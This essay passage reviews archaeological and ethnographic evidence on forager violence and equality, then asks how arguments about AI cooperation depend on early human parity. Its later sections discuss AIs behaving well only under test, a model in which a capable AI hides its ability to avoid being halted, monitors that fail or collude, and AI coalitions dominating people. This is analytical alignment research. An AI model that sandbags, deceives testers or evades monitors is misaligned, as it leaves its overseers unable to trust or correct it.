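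The 148 events are therefore useful evidence of why foragers killed one another, but poor evidence of how often they went to war. Glowacki cites older surveys in which about 90 per cent of forager societies had some war, and concludes that most fought at least occasionally. That conclusion is well supported, but it does not show that war killed a large share of people, because a society that had one raid in a generation would still count as having war.

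Some recorded deaths are murders of foragers by settlers, and counting them inflates estimates of how often foragers killed one another. Bowles says this affects only two of his 23 cases, and that removing them lowers the average from 14 to 13 per cent. But colonial rule could also suppress fighting, and he points out that all 21 societies in Fry and Söderberg's sample lived under at least the formal authority of a state when ethnographers described them.

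Glowacki cites a study of people killed in wars between American troops and Native Americans, in which only about one arrow in three damaged bone. If each arrow has that chance of damaging bone, one arrow leaves no mark 67 per cent of the time, and three arrows leave none 30 per cent of the time. A man shot as often as /Twi would almost certainly have marked bones, but a man killed by one poisoned arrow might look as if he had died of illness.

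Many early skeletons are also too incomplete to show how the person died. Only about a dozen African sites from nearly 200,000 years have especially informative human remains, and most of the finds are teeth or isolated pieces of bone. Haas and Piscitelli's survey is therefore reasonable evidence that large massacres were uncommon, at least where many skeletons survive, but it is weak evidence against occasional ambushes and executions.

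Researchers have identified 61 skeletons from before the end of the Ice Age with signs of trauma. Based on the share of intergroup killings among recent foragers, Glowacki suggests that about 20 to 30 of these injuries came from attacks by other groups. He calls the estimate extremely rough. It may well be too high, because it attributes all 61 injuries to violence, and some could have been accidents.

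### Jebel Sahaba and Nataruk

Jebel Sahaba is a cemetery in Sudan that is more than 13,000 years old. Earlier work found signs of violent death on 24 of 58 skeletons, and many writers took the site as evidence of a single battle or massacre. When Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined the bones in 2021, they counted at least 61 people and found injuries on 41 of them, including three-quarters of the adults and half of the children and adolescents, according to Glowacki. Two children, aged about four and five, were found with five stone artefacts that were probably weapon tips.

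Some of the injuries had healed, so their victims had survived earlier violence. Crevecoeur and colleagues therefore think that people there suffered repeated raids or ambushes over a fairly short time. The site is the best evidence of intense violence between Late Pleistocene groups, but it may not have been typical even of its own region, since Bowles's figure for another burial site nearby is 3 per cent.

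Nataruk, in Kenya, is more disputed. Marta Mirazón Lahr and colleagues (2016) described the remains of 27 people, including 12 fairly complete skeletons, ten of which had apparently fatal injuries. Some of the dead seemed to have had their hands tied. The team concluded that one group of foragers had massacred another. Christopher Stojanowski and colleagues argued in *Contesting the massacre at Nataruk* (2016) that some of the skull damage could have happened after death, and that people might have buried the bodies at different times. Lahr's team rejected these objections.

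At least some of the people at Nataruk probably died violently, since one man had a stone blade embedded in his skull. It is less certain that they all died in one attack. The site dates to the early Holocene, only about 10,000 years ago.

We can't tell from either site how people governed themselves. Raiders would leave the same kinds of wounds whether they chose a leader for the day, followed a hereditary chief or just agreed to go together.

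### Whether peace is evidence of equality

The !Kung had no recorded killings from the mid-1950s to the mid-1970s, but during that time they took some of their quarrels to a court backed by a state. The Tswana authorities had appointed a headman, Isak Utugile, in 1948, and his court became very popular. According to Lee, it relieved people of having to resolve serious disputes under the threat of revenge. But he warns against exaggerating its effect, because two killings took place in the Dobe area after the appointment.

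Other peoples may have been peaceful because they were weak. Glowacki argues that the Semai of Malaysia avoided violence partly because they feared their more powerful neighbours, and that the Semang had been driven from their homes and learned to retreat. Peace of this kind is not evidence that a people were equal among themselves, though they may have been.

Hierarchy can also reduce violence. The Plains police held back war parties, and a chief who can punish killers may prevent a feud. A 2023 study of 382 skeletons from the Nile valley found more violent injuries among people of the late Pleistocene than among their more densely settled successors in the early Holocene. We do not know how equal either population was, but violence did not have to rise when people settled down.

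The one good reason to connect peace with equality is that both are easier when people can leave. That makes freedom of movement the evidence to look for, since a low homicide rate is only an indirect sign of it.

### Whether violence is evidence against equality

Bruce Knauft's work on the Gebusi of New Guinea gives the clearest reason to doubt this inference. The Gebusi had no chiefs, disliked boasting and were generally gentle with one another, but killings, mostly of suspected sorcerers, caused about a third of adult deaths. In *Reconsidering Violence in Simple Human Societies* (1987), Knauft argued that politically equal societies can combine a peaceful daily life with a high homicide rate, and that the !Kung and some Inuit show a similar pattern. The Gebusi also grew some of their food, so their homicide rate should not be used as an estimate for foragers.

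Equality may even make some killings more likely. When a fight breaks out among the !Kung, nobody has the authority to separate the two sides and impose a settlement. If every man has poisoned arrows and relatives who will avenge him, one death can easily lead to another.

The same weapons can also make people careful. During a fight, the !Kung try hardest to separate men aged 20 to 50, who are most likely to use their arrows. They also discourage boasting, partly because it can lead to violence. A bully who knows that his neighbours could ambush him may back down after some teasing. Levelling can therefore depend on the threat of killing even where killing is rare.

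This makes the number of executions a poor measure of levelling. Imagine three camps:

- In the first, everyone knows that a tyrant would die, so nobody tries to become one.
- In the second, people kill a violent man every few generations.
- In the third, one man rules and the others are too frightened to resist.

Neither the first nor the third camp has executions, but one is equal and the other is not. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what happens when someone gives an order or takes too much meat.

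War does not settle whether foragers were egalitarian either, because men can be equals at home and still kill outsiders together. Even the !Kung seem to have raided other groups in the distant past, and Glowacki notes that forager raids usually needed no commanders. Buitron and colleagues describe a form of egalitarianism in which people treat each other as equals only within defined groups, and the worst violence occurs at the boundaries between groups.

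But war can create inequality when raiders take captives. Kaska raiders in north-western Canada killed the men they attacked and took women as wives, sometimes tying them up at first to stop them escaping. A camp with such captives was not a society of equals, even if no raider could command another.

The threat of killing also protected men more than women. The same weapons that kept men from dominating one another could help a man dominate his wife. In the Fry and Söderberg cases, nine husbands killed their wives, but no wife killed her husband. Women took part in only about 4 per cent of the killings. In one of Lee's cases, a !Kung man stabbed his wife with a poisoned arrow for adultery and then fled.

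## How far arguments about AI depend on equality among early humans

Some arguments about AI start from how humans became moral. If people learned to cooperate by living among others of similar power, AI systems might learn to cooperate the same way, or a system much stronger than everyone else might never learn to. Both conclusions depend on claims about early foragers, but few writers on AI seem to cite research on them.

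Authors writing about AI mostly argue from biology, game theory or political institutions, so it takes some work to see whether their conclusions depend on early humans having been equal. The main exception is Hendrycks (2023), who draws on Boehm in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* to explain why punishment never got rid of bullies, what a conscience is for, and how weak individuals can control a strong one. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) cites Boehm for a much narrower point, that high-ranking chimpanzees usually have more offspring.

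### Three arguments from parity

In the hopeful argument, morality is a way of solving problems of cooperation. People who live together do better if they keep promises, share food and avoid killing one another, and over time they came to value such behaviour. AIs that have to deal with one another and with people will face similar problems, so they might arrive at similar values. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) applies this approach to super-AIs while discussing why we see no sign of alien civilisations. It analyses living beings, societies and AIs in the same way, by comparing changes that make them more callous with changes that make them more considerate.

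In *Niceness is unnatural*, Nate Soares describes and rejects a version of the argument that concerns training. He tentatively attributes it to Divia Eden, John Wentworth and supporters of shard theory, the view that training gives a mind many small learned motives rather than a single goal. In this version, a young AI develops among other agents, and its training rewards it for treating them well and penalises it for crossing them. Real kindness may be one of the most common ways to succeed in those conditions. The argument draws some support from the fact that sociopaths have not taken over the human population. People are fairly good at spotting those who only pretend to care, and the pretenders do worse.

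Writers who worry about AI draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. Hendrycks expects AIs to trade favours with people only while people have something to offer. He notes that humans often cooperate with other humans but rarely with ravens, and thinks humans and AIs will lack the "similarity, equality, and mutual interdependence" that make cooperation worthwhile. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), negotiation relies on a balance of power, and superintelligent agents may resemble an invasive species, since companies design AI to do what people already do. The version of the argument that depends on equal power is that people became moral because their neighbours could stop them, whereas nobody could stop a superintelligence.

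The institutional argument is that if foragers stayed equal because they could check one another, people could try to set up similar checks deliberately. Hendrycks proposes a reverse dominance hierarchy of AIs, in which many systems would cooperate, with human help, to stop any one of them from seizing power. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities and letting AIs take part in democratic institutions. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes balancing power among people, companies, states and AI systems. Its measures include oversight bodies that can demand evidence, expiry dates on an AI's authority to make decisions, and public AI infrastructure.

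### The premises behind the arguments

Spelled out in full, the historical reasoning has five premises:

1. Rough parity existed among early humans, so a few people could stop or kill anyone.
2. Coalitions used that ability to restrain people who tried to dominate.
3. This went on for long enough, among enough of the population, to shape inherited dispositions.
4. Those dispositions became values that people hold for their own sake, and not just caution about getting caught.
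5. AI development is similar to human evolution in the relevant respect (the hopeful argument) or different from it (the worried argument).

The hopeful and worried arguments both depend on premises 1 to 4 but differ on premise 5. The worried argument also requires that only parity could have made people moral, because otherwise an AI might become moral some other way.

The institutional argument depends much less on equality among early humans. If some camps of armed equals have kept ambitious men in check, such arrangements can work, regardless of how most Ice Age people lived. The argument also doesn't depend on whether levelling changed anyone's genes.

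The disputes about foragers therefore affect different parts of the reasoning:

| Finding | Premise | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| There is no clear Pleistocene evidence of armed guards, though guards would leave little trace | 1 | Rough parity is likely but not certain |
| Northwest Coast commoners may have been able to kill a chief and still lived under one | 2 | People with rough parity do not always use it to level |
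| Executions were rare among the !Kung, and the known cases mostly targeted killers | 2 and 3 | Coalitions could stop dangerous men, but selection through execution was probably weak |
| Some Pleistocene people lived in rich habitats where chiefs were possible | 3 | Fewer births may have taken place under levelling |
| Contact with farmers and states changed recent foragers' politics | 3 | It is harder to estimate how common levelling used to be |
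| In a private game, most Hadza who started ahead gave nothing away | 4 | Fair shares may depend on other people's demands |
| Levelling weakened when some !Kung settled down | 4 | The habit may depend on circumstances more than on fixed values |
| Forager equality was mainly equality among men | 5 | AIs could treat one another as equals and still dominate people |

Singh and Glowacki's diverse histories model therefore mainly affects premise 3. It hardly affects premise 1, because people can have rough parity with a chief.

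### How much equality natural selection would need

Even many unequal Ice Age societies would not refute premise 3. Natural selection can change a population whose members live in different ways, as long as pressure in one direction outweighs pressure in the other.

Geneticists estimate how much a trait's average changes per generation by multiplying the trait's heritability by the strength of selection. Heritability is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. The strength of selection is the difference in the trait between the average parent, counting each parent once per child, and the average person.

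Suppose the trait is restraint, meaning a weaker tendency to dominate others, and its heritability is 0.3. Under levelling, restrained people have slightly more surviving children, so selection for restraint is 0.02 standard deviations per generation. The average then rises by 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 standard deviations each generation, or 0.6 over 100 generations, which is about 2,500 years. By then, the average person would be more restrained than about 73 per cent of the original population.

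Now suppose that hierarchy selects against restraint just as strongly. If *p* is the share of births that take place under levelling, the shift over 100 generations is 0.6 × (2*p* − 1):

| Births under levelling | Shift in restraint after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 88% | 0.46 |
| 75% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.12 |

The 88 per cent row matches the example in which rich habitats held about a quarter of all people and half of those people had chiefs. In that case, selection would still favour restraint, at about three-quarters of full strength.

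The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Heritability and the strength of selection stay the same for 100 generations.
- People from equal and unequal societies have children together often enough to form one population.
- Nothing else, such as war or choice of spouse, affects selection on restraint.
- Hierarchy selects against restraint exactly as strongly as levelling selects for it.

There is little reason to expect the last of these to be exactly true. If hierarchy selected against restraint three times as strongly as levelling selected for it, 75 per cent of births would have to occur under levelling for the two effects to cancel out. But hierarchy could also favour restraint in most people. A chief may have many children because he dominates others, but commoners are far more numerous, and those who defy him may lose their homes or their lives.

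The figure of 0.02 is also only an illustration, and executions as rare as the four that Lee recorded would not produce it. If the population of 1,500 included about 400 adult men, about 0.6 per cent of men would be executed over a 30-year adult life. Suppose each victim was two standard deviations more domineering than average and lost half the children he would otherwise have had. Selection would then be about 0.006 standard deviations per generation among men, and about 0.003 across both sexes. Most of the selection needed to reach 0.02 would have to come from milder penalties, such as refusing a bully help or a wife.

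Time could make up for weak selection. The Late Pleistocene lasted about 4,700 generations, and if 55 per cent of births took place under levelling, the formula gives a shift of 0.6 after 1,000 generations. But extending the formula that far warrants little confidence, because selection uses up genetic variation and too much restraint has disadvantages too.

Small, mobile groups were probably the most common arrangement for most of this period, so a net push towards restraint is plausible, but it is far from established because such groups did not necessarily practise levelling. Children may also learn restraint mostly from the people around them, in which case it could spread or disappear within decades without any genetic change.

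### Whether pressure from equals produces good motives

Levelling could favour people who do not want to dominate, or people who want to but hide it when they might get caught. Both would look restrained in an egalitarian camp, but only the first would stay restrained after gaining enough power to ignore everyone else.

Hendrycks, following Boehm, thinks many people have aggressive and deceptive tendencies but behave well when someone is watching. Boehm compares them to snakes whose "poison sacs remain intact". Societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, but these people can avoid the punishment and pass their tendencies on.

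AIs could escape selection in the same way. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted more on the road. An AI that could recognise a test might behave well until its developers released it. Developers would keep the systems that passed, including those that behaved well only during tests.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models a related problem, in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. A capable AI then gains by hiding its ability if the expected benefit of being allowed to continue exceeds what it loses by hiding. If continuing is worth 100 units to the AI and testers detect hidden ability 30 per cent of the time, the AI gains by hiding whenever it loses less than 70 units by doing so. This also applies to well-intentioned AIs that value continuing, so concealment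 would not prove that an AI had bad goals.

The Hadza game also supports this, because people divided tokens less evenly in private than their sharing in camp might suggest. Levelling is therefore better evidence that peers can make one another behave well than that they come to care about one another. This makes premise 4 the weakest historical step in the hopeful argument.

But fear of punishment can also become a real conscience. People sometimes return money that nobody has noticed is missing. Boehm thought conscience evolved because it helped people avoid actions that others would punish. Hendrycks suggests giving AIs an artificial version, a separate component that assesses each action the AI considers and blocks immoral ones. To be useful, it would have to keep working when nobody was watching and withstand the AI's attempts to remove it.

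### Whether morality came only from parity

Human morality has other possible sources, and they do not all require the weaker side to be dangerous:

| Source of moral behaviour | What the weaker side needs | What happens if an AI becomes much stronger and self-sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling | The ability to hurt or exclude the stronger side | People lose this protection |
| Choice of partners | Something the stronger side wants and cannot easily get elsewhere | People lose this protection once AIs can replace what they supply |
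| Kinship and parental care | Nothing, if the stronger side already cares | People keep this protection only if the AI cares about them |

Parental care is the clearest counterexample to the idea that morality requires equality. A baby cannot punish its mother and cannot repay her for years, but she usually looks after it. Some human concern for others probably grew out of this relationship, so the argument for worrying about AI fails if it assumes that only equals can be moral towards one another.

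That is not very reassuring, because AIs are not our parents. Hendrycks thinks kinship would make AIs favour one another, and notes that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who argues that an AI will replace humans unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. If Hinton is right, people could be safe without parity, but someone would have to find a way to make AIs care about them like that.

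Choice of partners can protect people who are weak but useful. An old man who knows where to find water may be welcome in any camp, although nobody fears him. But Mohseni points out that partner choice between species also depends on being able to withhold something the other side needs. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, and this didn't require anyone to dislike the animals.

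Unequal foragers are better evidence for the worried argument about AI than equal ones. Northwest Coast chiefs had much the same evolved dispositions as the !Kung, but they controlled salmon streams, and some of them owned slaves. Chiefs treated commoners, who could leave, much better than slaves, who could not. If inherited morality reliably restrained people whatever their power, the way chiefs treated people should have depended less on whether those people could leave.

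*The Amplifier Theory of Human Hierarchy* (2026), an essay about human societies, not AI, generalises from such cases. It attributes nearly all lasting hierarchy to "amplifiers", meaning anything that extends someone's power beyond what everyone else can resist, such as a fishing site, a granary or a better weapon. This is too simple, since many settled foragers with reliable food had no known inequality. But the weaker claim that dominance becomes more likely as leverage grows fits the evidence well.

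The mathematical model in *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution* (2008) gives another reason to expect this. In the model, weak individuals can form large alliances that keep a group equal, much as Boehm described. It draws on the Lanchester–Osipov square law, under which a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. One man would then need to be 25 times as strong as an ordinary person to match five of them, compared with five times if strength added up. Few people could come close to that, so a group can usually beat a stronger individual.

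Equality becomes unstable in the model when individual fighting ability varies widely and the square law no longer applies. An AI could differ from a person by much more than one person differs from another. It might also outnumber its opponents if it could run many copies of itself.

Critics of the nomadic-egalitarian model therefore weaken the worried argument only slightly when they find more chiefs in the past. Their evidence weakens Premise 3, but it also adds cases in which people with enough leverage dominated others.

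### The worried argument without any history

Mohseni reaches a similar conclusion using bargaining theory, without assuming anything about foragers. In his model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and he asks when people end up at least as well off as they were before AI. They can do so with only part of the resources, because AI makes resources more productive. If it makes them four times as productive in human hands, people need only a quarter.

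An AI that does not care about people will leave them that quarter only if they have enough leverage. Their leverage comes from the output the AI would lose without their cooperation and the output they could destroy if bargaining failed, which together must exceed a quarter of what the AI could produce. The table is also based on the assumption that a quarter of resources is enough to keep human labour and institutions going.

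| Output the AI would lose without human help | Output people could destroy | Could people keep a quarter of resources? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | Yes |
| 15% | 15% | Yes |
| 0% | 30% | Yes, but the AI would be better off without people |
| 5% | 10% | No |
| 0% | 0% | No |

"Yes" means only that an acceptable deal exists. A very strong bargainer could still push people below their old standard of living, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal. The family at the chief's salmon stream was in the same position.

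Rough parity gave foragers something close to the power to destroy output. A Hadza man could be safe from his neighbours without being useful to them, because he could shoot them. Mohseni expects this kind of leverage to shrink as AI grows more capable, because a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller share of what the AI can produce.

Once people have no leverage, their welfare depends on how much weight the AI gives it compared with the AI's own goal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula for the minimum weight gives about 0.28 for an AI with a capability of 1, 0.80 for 10 and 0.975 for 100. These numbers depend on the units, but in any fixed units the minimum approaches 1 as capability grows if the AI always has valuable uses for more resources. If its goals are easier to satisfy, a much lower weight would be enough.

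Mohseni assumes that AIs will need people less and less, and does not derive this from the model. New tasks for humans could keep appearing instead. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers a more general reply, that agents with clashing goals have often coexisted and that a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI didn't want anything they had. The disagreement is about whether the AI would compete with people for land, energy and materials, which can't be settled by studying the politics of Ice Age bands.

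### Soares's objection

Soares doubts that AIs would become kind even if premises 1 to 4 were all true and developers could expose AIs to the social pressures that made humans kind. In his view, kindness spread among our ancestors because it led to more children, presumably by helping people gain trust and form alliances. An agent could get the same benefits by building a reputation for honesty, making its thinking easy to inspect, or merging with its allies.

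Human kindness also has many details that could have turned out differently. People vary in how long their patience lasts, which kinds of cheating they notice and how far they adopt other people's goals as their own. A mind very unlike ours could settle all of these differently and end up with something we would not recognise as kindness.

Empathy is one of Soares's examples. People may use much of the same mental machinery to understand themselves and others, so that imagining someone else's pain is a little painful. An AI might have separate machinery for each, and could then accurately predict what hurts people without being bothered by it. Soares uses the example to show that the same training can have different effects on minds that work differently. He does not claim it proves that AIs will lack empathy.

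He also worries about what happens when an AI examines its own motives. It might notice that it is kind to a person in front of its camera but not to people far away. A human who noticed this inconsistency might try to care more about distant people, but the AI could instead remove it by no longer caring about the person in front of it.

These are good reasons not to expect kindness to appear automatically in any group of interacting AIs, but they are less decisive against deliberate attempts to create it. Developers can train AIs on examples of human behaviour, study how children learn to care about others, and change a system that turns out badly, all without repeating human evolution. Soares would still doubt that this kindness could survive the AI's own reflection.

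This disagreement is about minds and training, so better evidence about foragers would not resolve it. The objection would be just as strong even if every Ice Age band had been perfectly equal.

### Whether people can build parity

The institutional argument depends least on the distant past, but it still requires lasting parity. According to Hendrycks, a coalition of AIs can restrain its members only while no single one is stronger than all the rest combined. He warns that power often becomes very concentrated, and that AIs may have no good equivalent of the weapons that let weak people threaten strong ones.

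Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. If AIs became dramatically stronger, he thinks models of strategic conflict would no longer apply, just as they do not apply to people who step on anthills. He also wants to cap improvements in capability, because a bargain is hard to keep when one side is rapidly gaining power.

The case for giving AIs legal rights has a similar limit. Peter Salib and Goldstein have argued that rights to hold property and make contracts would let humans and AIs trade repeatedly and both benefit. They set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people. Mohseni adds that a law can bind such a system only if it is enforced, and if another AI enforces it, the outcome depends on that AI's values.

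The monitors could also stop doing their job. In Mohseni's model, aligned AIs leave some resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and therefore grow faster unless someone sanctions them. Suppose aligned AIs leave people a quarter of their resources. If monitors catch 80 per cent of misaligned AIs and confiscate half of their resources, the expected loss is 40 per cent. That is more than the quarter misaligned AIs gain by leaving people nothing, so they die out. If monitors catch only 40 per cent, the expected loss falls to 20 per cent and misaligned AIs spread.

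The danger is greater if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, because detection gets worse as more of the AIs become misaligned. With the same starting figures, misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than 37.5 per cent of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they monitor. The Kansa dealt with a similar problem on the Plains by whipping policemen who failed to punish offenders.

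AIs might also check one another without protecting people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) responds to *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book whose authors expect a variety of AIs to recreate the checks and balances of the US Constitution. The post suggests that such AIs might restrain one another but act like an unchecked government towards humans. In the discussion under *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, a commenter compares this to European colonisers, who joined forces against native peoples even while fighting one another.

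In some forager societies, men who could all stop one another from dominating still jointly controlled women, and Northwest Coast commoners had little reason to side with slaves. A coalition restrains the people its members see as a threat, but it may do nothing for outsiders. Humans would therefore need to be part of any balance of power among AIs, with something to contribute or withhold. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) want developers to make interdependence between people and AIs a basic design principle and to preserve human agency.

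According to the research group Epoch AI, the leading AI models had roughly equal scores on one measure in November 2026. But models with similar scores can still differ in power, because one company might run many more copies of its model, give it access to more important systems or let it act with less supervision.

The scores also don't measure how much power any of these models has compared with people, who still supply the chips and electricity and can shut a system down. A test of parity would have to measure what each AI could do without the cooperation of people and the other AIs, and how much they could damage it if it turned against them.
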